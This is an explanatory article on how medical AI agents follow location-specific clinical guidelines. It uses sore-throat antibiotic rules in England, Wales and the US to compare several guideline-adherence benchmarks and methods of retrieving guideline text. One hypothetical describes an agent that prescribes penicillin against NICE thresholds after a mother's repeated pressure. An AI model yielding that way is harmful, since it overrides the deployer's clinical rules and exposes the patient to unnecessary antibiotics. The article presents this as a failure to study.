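# Keeping medical AI agents to the clinical guidelines of the place where they are deployed

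## Medical agents, clinical guidelines and the problem of local rules

A medical agent is a language model that holds conversations about people's health and can also act through software tools, for example by looking up a record, booking an appointment, ordering a test or drafting a prescription for a doctor to sign. Its deployer is the hospital, company or public body that configures it and answers for its use. Two deployers can use the same model in very different places, such as a British general practice and an American pharmacy service that renews prescriptions. Doctors and pharmacists in those places work under different rules, and patients will expect the agent to follow the local ones too, but the model has no built-in setting for each place's rules.

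### What reaches the model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text before any patient encounters it. Retraining the model for one clinic is expensive and has to be repeated whenever the rules change, so deployers mostly supply clinic-specific information as part of the input at inference time, when the trained model is answering.

Suppose an agent handles sore-throat requests for a general practice in Leeds, and a mother types that her nine-year-old son has a bad throat. Before the model runs, the software around it assembles an input. The system prompt comes first and holds the deployer's standing instructions, which cover where the agent is working, what it may do there and which guidance applies. Descriptions of the available tools usually follow. The software may add part of the boy's record, such as his weight or a penicillin allergy. It may also perform retrieval,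 which means searching a document collection for relevant passages and adding them to the input. The mother's message comes last. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, perhaps one that fetches earlier prescriptions. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. This can happen several times before the mother sees anything.

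The agent's whole input, including the system prompt, any retrieved guideline passages and the mother's message, reaches the model as one stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Special markers show where the system prompt stops and the mother's message starts, but the markers are tokens too, and there is no separate channel for instructions. Whether a sentence from the deployer counts for more than one from a parent depends on what the model learned in training, where developers try to teach it a ranking of sources called an instruction hierarchy. A conventional dosing calculator stores its table in the program, so a number typed into the weight box cannot change the table. The agent, by contrast, receives a guideline passage and a parent's claim that the guideline has changed in the same stream of text.

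### What a clinical guideline is

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for diagnosis or treatment. Expert panels write guidelines by gathering the evidence and weighing the benefits and harms of each course of action. Health authorities, specialty societies and individual hospitals can all issue them. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,418 guideline documents published since 2015 by nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations from them. Canada supplied the largest share, at 22.3%, while the United States supplied 13.3%.

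Guideline panels indicate how strongly they make each recommendation. Many use a framework called GRADE, which rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, shows strength through its choice of verb. It tells clinicians to "offer" a treatment when the evidence of benefit is clear and strong, and to "consider" it when the benefit is less certain. An agent that turns "consider" into "give" has changed the recommendation, even if it names the correct drug and dose. NICE expects professionals to take its guidance fully into account, but even its strongest recommendations are not mandatory, and the clinician remains responsible for the decision about an individual patient.

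An agent must follow its deployer's own rules as well as the clinical guideline. The Leeds practice might decide that its agent may draft a prescription but never send one, or that it must pass every child under five to a doctor. These deployment rules set what the agent may do in that practice, regardless of the medical evidence on sore throats.

### Antibiotics for a sore throat

Viruses cause most sore throats, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The main bacterial cause is group A streptococcus, or strep. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that strep causes 20% to 30% of sore throats in children and 5% to 15% in adults. Clinicians can't reliably tell strep from a viral infection by looking at the throat, so guideline panels base the decision to prescribe antibiotics on a symptom score, a test, or both.

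In England, NICE tells clinicians to use one of two scores when deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. One of them, FeverPAIN, gives a point each for fever in the past 24 hours, pus on the tonsils, a visit within three days of the first symptoms, severely inflamed tonsils, and no cough or cold. For a score of 0 or 1, the guideline reads "Do not offer an antibiotic prescription." At 2 or 3, the clinician considers either no antibiotic or a back-up prescription, which the family uses only if the throat has not begun to improve within three to five days or gets markedly worse. At 4 or 5, an immediate prescription becomes an option. These thresholds do not apply to people who are very unwell or at high risk of complications. NICE limits prescribing because antibiotics shorten the illness by only about 16 hours on average, complications are unlikely without them, and every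 unnecessary course adds to antimicrobial resistance.

Under CDC guidance, American clinicians use a test to decide whether a sore throat needs antibiotics. Patients with clear viral symptoms don't need testing. For others, the clinician confirms strep with a rapid antigen test, which detects the bacterium on a throat swab, or with a laboratory culture. Patients of any age who test positive need antibiotics, and the standard penicillin course is ten days, whereas NICE allows five to ten. If a child over three has a negative rapid test, the clinician checks the result with a culture. CDC's reasons for this approach include fewer complications and less spread to other people. For children, it also mentions acute rheumatic fever, a rare consequence of strep infection that can damage the heart.

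The two countries' guidelines have recently come to look more alike than they are. In October 2025 the Infectious Diseases Society of America, whose guideline American doctors follow on this, published an update with a single recommendation, to use a clinical score to decide who should be tested. Guideline Central (2025) lists the recommendation as conditional, with very low certainty of evidence. Doctors in Ohio and Leeds may now both score the same child, but the doctor in Ohio would use the score to help decide whether to swab, and the doctor in Leeds to help decide whether to prescribe. The update's sections on treatment had not yet been published when Contemporary Pediatrics' *IDSA recommends use of scoring systems to guide testing* appeared, and the American rule may change again.

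### Why the rules differ from place to place

Guidelines vary between places partly because disease rates do. Where rheumatic fever is common, missing a strep infection is more dangerous. AusDoc's *New guidance supports antibiotics for unconfirmed strep A in patients* describes new Australian guidelines under which doctors treat high-risk children and adolescents without waiting for any confirmation, whereas the 2024 World Health Organization (WHO) guideline reserves antibiotics for confirmed cases.

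Panels can also judge the same test differently. NICE's *Rapid tests for group A streptococcal infections* (2019) recommended against routine use. NICE thought the tests were unlikely to improve prescribing much beyond what a score achieves, and so were a poor use of the health service's money. In July 2026, however, Health Technology Wales' *Guidance published on rapid antigen detection tests for group A streptococcal infections* (2026) recommended that pharmacies routinely offer the test to people with a sore throat.

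Welsh pharmacists had been testing since 2018, so the border with England makes a fair natural experiment. *Comparison of antibiotic provision associated with acute sore throat symptom management* (Matuluko, Mantzourani and colleagues, 2025) compares six months of pharmacy records from 2024. English pharmacists could supply an antibiotic at a FeverPAIN score of 4 or 5 without a test. Welsh pharmacists could supply one at a score of 2 or more, but only after a positive test. English pharmacists supplied antibiotics in 72.7% of 317,864 consultations, and Welsh pharmacists in 29.9% of 27,684. The difference in rules cannot explain the whole gap, because the English figures probably leave out the mildest cases and the two services trained their staff differently. Still, only 63% of the Welsh patients who scored 4 or 5 and had the test were positive, and the rest would have qualified for an antibiotic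 in England.

Rules also change over time. In December 2022, with severe strep infections rising, NHS England's *Group A streptococcus in children* (2022) lowered the threshold for treating a child to a FeverPAIN score of 3 and acknowledged that this departed from NICE guidance. NICE removed the children's prescribing table from its own guideline the same month. By February the wave had subsided, and NHS England's *Group A Streptococcus* (2023) restored the old rule, less than ten weeks after the interim one was introduced. The December document has no expiry date, so a document collection that still contains it will keep supplying it to an agent until someone removes it.

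Local guidance can also depend on what pharmacies have in stock. That same winter, when some pharmacies were struggling to obtain certain antibiotics, health service bodies in south east London issued the South East London Integrated Care System's *SEL Interim Prescribing Guidance for children aged 0 to 17 years*, based on the national text.

Suppose the boy in Leeds has a fever, fell ill yesterday and has no cough or cold. His tonsils are only mildly red and have no pus. His score is 3. How he should be treated depends on where he is and on the date.

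| Where and when | What the rule implies for a score of 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General practice, England, now | No antibiotic, or a back-up prescription; no routine test | NICE |
| General practice, England, December 2022 to February 2023 | Treatment with an antibiotic is an option | NHS England |
| Pharmacy, England, 2024 | No antibiotic from the pharmacist | Matuluko and colleagues |
| Pharmacy, Wales, 2024 | Test; antibiotic if positive | Matuluko and colleagues |
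| Clinic, United States, now | Test unless the illness is clearly viral; ten days of penicillin if positive | CDC |

A model left to its own training is suspected of tending towards the bottom row, because so much medical text is American, and there is some evidence for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google, uses patient cases written around topics on which the US and international editions of the clinical reference *BMJ Best Practice* differ. Google's Gemini models did worse on the international versions. Some answers mentioned NHS pathways and a 999 ambulance but applied criteria closer to American practice, which a clinician skimming for local vocabulary could easily miss.

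Marking thousands of such answers by hand is impractical, so Bergamaschi and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and gave it reference criteria drawn from the guidance. In a sample of 200 cases, its grade was identical to the physicians' 89% of the time. Those cases all came from the US editions, so this agreement only indirectly supports the judge's grades on regional differences. Much of the research on medical agents relies on model judges, and the percentages it reports depend on how accurately those judges grade.

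### Two requirements

The Leeds practice needs its agent to apply the right rule for its setting and to keep applying it regardless of user input.

The agent still has to take user input into account. Most of the boy's score depends on what his mother reports, such as when the fever began and whether he has been coughing. If she writes an hour later that he is having difficulty breathing, the agent has to change its answer at once, because NHS England advises parents to call 999 or go to an emergency department for that symptom. The agent should apply the rule to the facts she provides, but it should not replace the rule with another because of her messages.

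An agent can satisfy either requirement and fail the other. Suppose the Leeds agent has learned American practice from its training. It tells the mother that nothing can be decided without a swab, and that a positive result will mean ten days of penicillin. She objects that her surgery doesn't do swabs for sore throats. She insists, gets cross and claims to be a nurse, but the agent gives the same reply each time. No user can talk it out of its rule, but it is applying the rule for another country.

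Suppose the practice instead uses an agent that has NICE's recommendations right in every detail. The mother asks about her daughter, who has a cough and a runny nose and scores 1. The agent correctly replies that an antibiotic will not help and explains what to watch for. In her next three messages, the mother says that their old doctor always prescribed one, that the family flies on Saturday, and that she knows her own child. After the last of these, the agent drafts a prescription for penicillin, although the girl's score is still 1 and the agent would state the threshold correctly if asked in a new conversation. A test of single questions marked against NICE's guidance would catch the agent that demands swabs but pass this one, because the test includes no follow-up messages.

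## What it means to follow a guideline in a particular setting

The Leeds agent that asked for a swab was following a genuine recommendation, but one written for another country. Guideline panels rarely name the country in each recommendation because their readers know where they work. If an agent receives a single recommendation without the rest of the document, the text may not show where it applies.

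### The parts of a rule

A context-specific rule is a clinical recommendation or deployment rule that applies in one setting but may not apply in another. To apply one correctly, an agent needs to know the setting, the condition that triggers the rule, the action it requires or forbids, and any exceptions. The agent also needs to know how strong the rule is, who issued it, and which edition it is.

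The table below breaks down two rules in this way: an American recommendation on flu vaccination that Tan and colleagues use as an example, and the rule that the Leeds practice might set for young children.

| Part | Flu vaccination | Under-fives at the Leeds practice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | United States | Sore-throat requests to the practice's agent |
| Triggering condition | The person is at least six months old | The patient is under five |
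| Action | Vaccinate every year | Pass the case to a doctor |
| Exceptions | Contraindications to the vaccine | Emergency symptoms, for which the agent sends the family to 999 first |
| Strength | Recommended | Mandatory for the agent |
| Issuer | Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices | The practice |
| Edition | 2022–23 season | The version now in force |

Panels don't always keep a recommendation and its exceptions together. *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma*, the plan for a guideline on a blood cancer, has each recommendation state who should do what, to whom and when, and how strong the recommendation is, but puts the exceptions in a separate profile. Software that copied only the recommendation into an agent's input would omit the exceptions. When Tan and colleagues had a model extract recommendations from guidelines, they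 gave it fields for context, action, goal and strength, but none for exceptions.

The flu recommendation is clinical and the under-fives rule is a deployment rule, so different people can change them for different reasons. New evidence about the vaccine would give the committee reason to revise its recommendation. No clinical trial would show that the under-fives rule was wrong, but the practice can drop it whenever it likes, perhaps after hiring another nurse.

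The distinction also affects what the agent can tell a parent. NICE advises against antibiotics for a girl who scores 1, so the agent can explain that they are unlikely to help her. If the practice's rule stops the agent from deciding about a four-year-old, that rule doesn't indicate whether he needs antibiotics, so the agent should say that a doctor has to decide and hand the case over. Handing a case to a human clinician or an emergency service is called escalation.

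Both kinds of rule can apply to the same patient. For a ten-year-old who scores 5, NICE allows an immediate prescription, but the Leeds agent may only draft one. The agent follows both rules by drafting the prescription and leaving the decision to the doctor.

A recommendation's strength is easily lost when it is moved from one country's guidelines to another's. *Flying blind?* compares what German and English guidelines recommend for monitoring ten common chronic diseases. Of 60 German recommendations, 30 used the equivalent of "should", 24 "ought to" and five "may be considered", while one was too ambiguous to classify. Of 103 recommendations from NICE, 89 were classed as "should", 14 as "consider" and none as "must". The German middle grade has no obvious English counterpart, so an agent that moves a recommendation from one system to the other has to round its strength up or down. *Systematic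 and transparent inclusion of ethical issues and recommendations* cites research suggesting that human readers also do not always perceive a recommendation's strength as the panel intended.

Guidelines sometimes set two thresholds for the same action. *More Guidelines than states*, a study of how American lead-screening guidance varies, records one threshold at which a clinician may consider an intervention and another at which the clinician should carry it out. The relevant setting for such a rule may be a state, in which case "United States" in the system prompt would be too coarse.

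A new edition of a guideline can change how strongly a treatment is recommended without changing the treatment itself. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* gives the example of sudden hearing loss. The earlier guideline said that doctors must give 250 mg of intravenous prednisolone on three successive days. After reassessing the literature, the panel changed "must" to "should". An agent using the old edition would name a treatment that the panel still recommends, but would present it as close to obligatory.

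Some recommendations are too vague for anyone to apply consistently. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* is a checklist for judging, among other things, whether a clinician can tell when to act (decidability) and exactly what to do (executability). *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* reports that, of eight WHO recommendations, five met the standard for decidability and four for executability. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports that Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. An agent told to offer a treatment "if clinically appropriate" has to rely on its training to decide when the treatment is appropriate.

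### Knowing, naming and acting

An agent may know a recommendation but be unable to name the guideline it comes from, or fail to act on it when a patient needs it. Tan and colleagues measured these abilities separately with CPGBench, a benchmark built from the 32,155 recommendations they had extracted.

For each recommendation, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies the recommendation to a patient. In the detection test, the model under test read the whole conversation, listed the guideline recommendations it could find and gave the title of each source. In the adherence test, the researchers cut the conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation, and the model under test wrote the next reply without any guideline or extra instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

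The researchers tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. Detection ranged from 71.1% to 89.6%, correct titles from 3.6% to 29.7%, and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. The table shows five of the models, including the highest and lowest scorers on each test.

| Model | Recommendation detected | Correct title | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
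| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the rates themselves, which are a poor guide to what models can do now. GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B detected almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 acted on nearly three times as many. A deployer who tested only whether the models recognised its guidelines would have rated the two about equally.

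Tan and colleagues describe a "know-do" gap, but their two tests differ in more than whether they measure knowing or doing. In the detection test, the model is shown the doctor's advice and might recognize it as advice without having known it beforehand. DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first, had also written the conversations. In the adherence test, the model must give one particular recommendation in a single reply. A model that sensibly asked another question first would fail, even if it then gave the right advice in its next message.

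The grading was lenient in other ways. Where a guideline advises against an action, the judge could count a reply as adherent just for not suggesting it. By that standard, an agent that said nothing about antibiotics would comply with NICE's advice not to offer them, even though the mother had asked for some and needed an answer. In another case, the guideline recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp, for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o's reply said only that immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge passed it.

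To check the judge, clinicians and medical postgraduates graded 600 replies themselves. Their agreement with the judge on adherence was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers only replies the human graders marked as clearly right or clearly wrong. They marked about 44% as partial matches, and the judge, which had no middle grade, failed slightly more than half of those. The adherence rates therefore depend heavily on how strictly the judge grades partly correct replies.

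The overall rate also mixes recommendations that differ between places with others that are the same everywhere, which makes it harder for a deployer to tell whether a model follows local rules. GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release. The researchers inspected 20 such cases and found that guideline panels had sometimes carried old advice into a new edition, as with the flu recommendation, which reappeared for 2024–25. A model can follow recommendations like these without knowing which edition is in force. The human checks don't settle whether a model follows local rules either. Clinicians licensed in China assessed the quality of the conversations in Chinese translation, but the researchers asked them to judge clinical logic and leave cultural fit aside.

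The low rate of correct titles also matters because a doctor checking an agent's advice needs to know which body issued the guideline and when. No model gave the right title more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation. GPT-5 did best in most places, but DeepSeek-R1 and two Chinese-developed Qwen models did better on guidelines from mainland China.

### Following the steps in order

A guideline often lays out a series of decisions, and an agent can reach the right conclusion while missing some of them. Pathway adherence means making those decisions in order and reaching the right conclusion. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of pathway adherence, called MEGA-CDP, in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*.

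GPT-5.2 turned each of 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines, published between 2020 and 2025, into a decision tree. Every branching point in a tree is a yes-or-no question about the patient, and every endpoint is a conclusion. For sore throat, the first question might be whether the patient is very unwell, and one endpoint would be "no antibiotic". The trees contained 42,353 pathways, which are routes from the top of a tree to an endpoint. A model then wrote a patient case to fit each pathway. An inspection of the material from 500 guidelines found problems in fewer than 1% of the cases.

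Chen and colleagues gave every model the relevant guideline along with the case. A model relying on memory might follow another place's pathway or an older edition of the guideline. Supplying the text also makes failures easier to interpret, because they can't be explained by the model lacking the guideline.

In the single-turn version, the model reads the whole case, then lists its steps and states a conclusion. In the multi-turn version, it starts out knowing only what the patient wants to find out. It must ask the patient, played by another language model, yes-or-no questions one at a time until it has enough answers to reach a conclusion under the guideline. Its questions count as its pathway.

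Accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points when models had to ask for the facts. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 63.06% of single-turn cases and 23.73% of multi-turn ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.38% to 45.40%, which was still the best multi-turn result of the 16 models.

Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the format. The multi-turn instructions resemble deployment rules because they set how the model must conduct the interview, whatever the illness. GPT-5.4 completed only 74.77% of its dialogues in the required form. But format failures can't explain the whole fall. Even if every incomplete dialogue counted as an error, GPT-5.4 would have been right in only about 32% of the dialogues it finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished over 99% of its dialogues, and its accuracy still fell by 30 points.

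A more likely reason is that the written cases make the task too easy. Chen and colleagues told the model that wrote them to add nothing beyond the facts on the pathway, so every detail in a single-turn case is relevant and helps show which questions to consider. A mother writing to the Leeds practice will mention the school trip and leave out the fever, so the agent has to work out what to ask, as it does in the multi-turn test.

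The simulated patient can cause the opposite problem, in which the grader marks a model wrong even though it followed the guideline correctly. The patient is allowed to answer only "Yes" or "No", and when the case doesn't contain the answer, it invents one that fits. A model that asks a reasonable but unexpected question can therefore be given an invented fact that leads it to a conclusion the grader doesn't accept.

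Even in the single-turn test, a model's accuracy often didn't match how closely it followed the pathway. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest accuracy there, at 75.81%, but GPT-5.4 followed the expected steps much more closely. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were both about 63% accurate, but the one trained to reason at length before answering strayed further from the pathway. It may have worked through some steps in its reasoning and left them out of its final list. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) moves all of the guideline's decisions from the language model to a rule executor, ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same facts.

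An agent that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons may fail with the next patient. For example, NICE's sore-throat thresholds do not apply to people at high risk of complications. An agent that never asks about risk will still be right to refuse antibiotics to most children who score 1. The mistake will show only when the agent sees a child with a weakened immune system, and a test with few such children could miss it.

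### Measuring the distance between two pathways

To score a pathway, Chen and colleagues compare it with the reference pathway from the decision tree. A model judge first rates how well each of its steps matches each reference step. They convert the ratings into a consistency score between 0 and 1 and define the distance between two steps as 1 minus that score, so identical steps have a distance of 0.

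The two pathways may differ in length, so the researchers line them up with a method called dynamic time warping. The alignment has to begin by pairing the two first steps and end by pairing the two last. In between, it can move forward one step in either pathway or in both, but never backwards, and a step can appear in more than one pair. The method picks the alignment with the smallest total distance. The pathway consistency cost is that total divided by the number of pairs, so lower is better:

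cost = (sum of distances along the best alignment) ÷ (number of pairs in it)

Suppose the reference pathway includes three questions from the FeverPAIN score, and the agent asks only two. The distances are invented for illustration.

| Reference question | Agent's first question: fever | Agent's second question: severely inflamed tonsils |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in the past 24 hours? | 0 | 1 |
| Pus on the tonsils? | 0.8 | 0.6 |
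| Severely inflamed tonsils? | 1 | 0 |

The best alignment pairs fever and inflamed tonsils with themselves, each at a distance of 0, and pairs the missing question about pus with inflamed tonsils, at a distance of 0.6. The average distance over the three pairs is 0.2. Pairing the pus question with fever instead would raise the total distance from 0.6 to 0.8.

A cost of 0.2 is better than any model's average in the study. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.28 on single-turn cases. But the cost measures how closely the steps match and doesn't weight them by importance, and the missing question could change the treatment. If the boy has pus on his tonsils and a true score of 4, the agent will count 3, and an immediate prescription will no longer be an option.

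Suppose the agent asks all three questions in reverse order, with the same distances between questions. The alignment must pair fever with inflamed tonsils at the start and again at the end, at a distance of 1 each time. The two questions about pus match in the middle. The total distance is 2 over three pairs, an average of 0.67. This agent has gathered every fact and will calculate the correct score, because the points can be added in any order. Yet by this measure it has done more than three times as badly as the agent that left a question out.

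Order matters when one step determines whether the next is appropriate. For example, a clinician following CDC guidance needs the result of the strep test before prescribing. But the reference order in MEGA-CDP doesn't always come from the guideline. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to split joint criteria into successive questions, so when a guideline requires two findings together, the resulting tree may put them in an order the panel never intended.

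Two human graders saw a reference pathway and two attempts at it, and were asked which attempt was closer to the reference. Their choices matched those given by the measure in 90% of 200 comparisons, and the graders agreed with each other equally often. Because the question was about closeness to the reference, this result does not establish that the reference was the only acceptable route.

The choice of judge and formula also affects the results. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, GPT-5.4's single-turn cost fell from 0.28 to 0.18. It ranked first under both judges, so its rank does not depend on using a judge from its own developer. The formula made more difference to Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model. Its cost on multi-turn cases was worse than most models', but it ranked first of all 16 on an alternative measure, which counts how many reference steps a model covers in the right order and ignores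 any extra ones. It probably asked many additional questions. Whether that is a fault depends on the deployer. A practice worried about missed symptoms may prefer a long interview, but a tired parent may give up halfway through.

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) compares the decision points used by a model and a physician, without a fixed order or a model judge. Thirteen physicians, nearly all board-certified oncologists, traced 121 real lung-cancer patients through the decision tree of an American cancer guideline. The score is the number of decision points that the model and the physician shared, divided by the number that either used. In the sore-throat example, the agent that omitted a question would score 0.67 and the agent that reversed the order would score 1, which is the opposite of how the pathway cost ranks them.

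Models in this study had to find the relevant facts in patients' notes that averaged almost 55,000 characters. The best models, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and o3, matched the physician's final treatment in 36% of cases, and their overlap with the physician's pathway was about 0.48.

Unell and colleagues also tested whether synthetic cases could replace real ones. They generated artificial patient notes by two methods, and both ranked the eight model configurations in nearly the same order as the real cases did. But the scores were typically off by 0.11 with one method and 0.43 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this holds beyond lung cancer, MEGA-CDP's synthetic cases are reasonable for comparing models but much weaker for predicting how often an agent will be right in a clinic.

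Even with real patients, a percentage score can make the reference answer look more certain than it is. Two physicians independently annotated 11 of the lung-cancer cases and chose the same treatment in seven, so a model that always matched the first physician would have disagreed with the second in four. One of these disagreements came from a mistake in staging the tumour, one came from assumptions about the patient's history, and two were about whether the patient's earlier care had followed the guideline.

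## Supplying guideline text to the model

In the MEGA-CDP test, Chen and colleagues gave every model the right guideline along with the case. In a clinic, the deployer has to get the right guideline to the model in a form it can use. The deployer can write rules into the system prompt, supply whole documents, retrieve passages, prepare shortened excerpts or let the model search the web. The deployer can also have the model select lines from the guideline instead of wording the answer itself.

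### Rules in the system prompt

The Leeds practice could write the FeverPAIN thresholds into its system prompt in about a dozen lines. The agent would then receive them in every conversation without relying on a search to find them. Deployment rules suit this method well because there are usually few of them and the practice writes them itself.

Someone has to condense a clinical guideline before supplying it to the model. They may drop an exception or turn "consider" into "give", and they have to repeat the work whenever the guideline changes. The method also becomes unwieldy as the agent's job grows. A hospital with guidelines on hundreds of conditions would have to send all of them with every message, although almost none would apply to the patient.

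The regional test by Bergamaschi and colleagues suggests that it is not enough to tell the model where it is working and rely on its training for the rest. Every prompt named the country and the place of practice. Without any guideline text, the models followed the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* in about 69% of American cases, but the International edition in only about 58% of the matching cases set elsewhere.

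### Comparing the methods on the same cases

The same study compares most of the other methods. It used 354 monographs from the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* and 82 from the International edition. A monograph is a long reference article on a single condition or topic. Gemini 3 Flash broke each monograph into structured records, such as a decision tree for treatment, and then wrote patient cases from those records. Automated checks compared the records and cases with the original text.

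The core test has 3,200 cases, all from US monographs, split equally among differential diagnosis (working out which conditions could explain the symptoms), investigations, treatment and complications. Seven Gemini models answered each case five times under each method. Gemini 3.8 Flash then graded every answer on a four-level scale. The lowest grade was for major deviations, such as an unsafe dose, and the highest for answers that matched the guidance or gave an acceptable alternative. Guideline adherence is the share of answers with the highest grade.

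The table shows the results for the weakest model, the strongest and one in between.

| Text supplied | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Full monographs chosen by the model | 73.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts chosen by the model | 78.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| The correct full monograph | 77.5% | 87.0% | 92.4% |
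| The correct excerpt | 86.1% | 93.0% | 96.2% |

Major deviations made up less than 1% of answers for every model and method. Most failures were omissions or poorer choices that did not put the patient in immediate danger.

Google's researchers used Gemini models to write the cases, answer them and grade the answers. The grading model might therefore favour answers that resemble its own. This matters less when comparing two methods that use the same model than when reading the percentages as a measure of clinical quality. The researchers tested only the smaller Flash and Flash Lite models, so the results may differ for Google's largest models or other developers' models.

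The judge's 89% agreement with physicians is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears. The physicians saw the judge's initial rating before giving their own, and the researchers then adjusted the judge's instructions using the same 200 cases. The physicians gave 158 of the 200 answers the highest grade, so a judge that gave every answer that grade would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Of the 42 answers the physicians marked down, the final judge gave 13 the highest grade. It also marked down eight answers that the physicians had not, so the two kinds of error partly offset each other in the overall adherence rate.

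### Whole guidelines and shorter excerpts

All seven models did better with the correct excerpt than with the correct full monograph. A monograph covers many kinds of patient, and a model can apply a rule meant for a different group. In one case, a patient had a trapped nerve in the lower back and a foot that had become weak. The guidance called for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs with the excerpt, but it usually delayed or declined the scan when given the full monograph, because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain that had lasted less than six weeks.

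An excerpt can also omit guidance the patient needs. In a case of Crohn's disease with a draining fistula, the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered the right tests but left out the antibiotics, which appeared in the treatment section. With the full monograph, it included them. Failures like this were less common than failures caused by the extra material in a full monograph. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 7.6% of cases with the full monograph and 3.8% with the excerpt.

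The comparison is probably biased towards excerpts, though. Gemini wrote the cases from the same structured records that served as the excerpts, and the researchers supplied the section that matched the type of case. A deployer would not know in advance that a patient's problem belonged under "investigations". When the models selected the text themselves, which is a fairer comparison, excerpts still did better by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well choosing its own excerpts as it did when given the correct full monograph. A deployer using a small model may therefore gain as much from shortening its documents as from improving its search.

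Excerpting a guideline can introduce mistakes, and an exception left out of an excerpt will be missing from every conversation that uses it. Bergamaschi and colleagues used automated checks to flag omissions and any drug, dose or test that did not appear in the source. A deployer can also ask a clinician to compare each excerpt with the original, which is practical because the excerpt changes only when the guideline does.

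### Finding the right passage

A deployer with a large collection of guidelines can use retrieval to select text for each question. The software usually splits the documents into short passages beforehand and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and returns the passages with the most similar embeddings. Many systems also search for matching words.

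*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by asking five models 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, once with retrieval and once without. The retrieval software supplied five passages for each question, which included the relevant part of the guideline 92% of the time.

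A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found invented or contradictory claims in 42% of answers generated without retrieval and 4% of those generated with it. Accuracy was an average of 0.64 points higher with retrieval on a five-point scale. The three weaker models gained the most, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were not statistically significant.

Three specialists also rated the answers and found a similar gain in accuracy. The ratings were meant to be blind, but the specialists correctly guessed which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. Their expectations may therefore have influenced their scores. The judge's scores closely matched theirs, so its scores may have the same bias. The fall in invented claims is stronger evidence, because the judge checked each answer against a reference and the fall was large for all five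 models.

Retrieval often fails to give the model the text it needs. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, tested four older models on 85 questions about German guidelines for stroke and narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. The researchers attributed 80% of the wrong answers from systems with retrieval to the search. Sometimes the software had returned text about a different procedure on the same artery. In other cases it had made a table unreadable when converting the document, or the answer was scattered across several passages.

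The same team compared five search methods on 384 artificial questions. Keyword search put the right passage in its top five results 82.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding method. The difference was not statistically significant, but deployers should not assume that embedding search will find more because it is newer.

Splitting a document can also separate a rule from its exceptions. A search for "FeverPAIN score 1" might return NICE's thresholds without the warning about high-risk patients if the software put them in different passages.

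Retrieval is harder still when the diagnosis is unknown. In the *BMJ Best Practice* study, the models searched by choosing up to five monographs from a list of 354 titles. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of differential diagnosis cases. The 92% that Vollmer and colleagues report comes from questions about one disease with one guideline, so it doesn't indicate how well a search would work for a patient with an unexplained fever.

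Retrieving more documents helps only up to a point. When Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose as many as nine monographs, it found the right one more often, but most of what it retrieved was irrelevant, and its guideline adherence barely improved beyond three monographs. An agent talking to a patient could also ask questions until it has a better idea of the condition, then search again. The study did not test this, because every model received the full case at the start and answered once.

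### Searching the web

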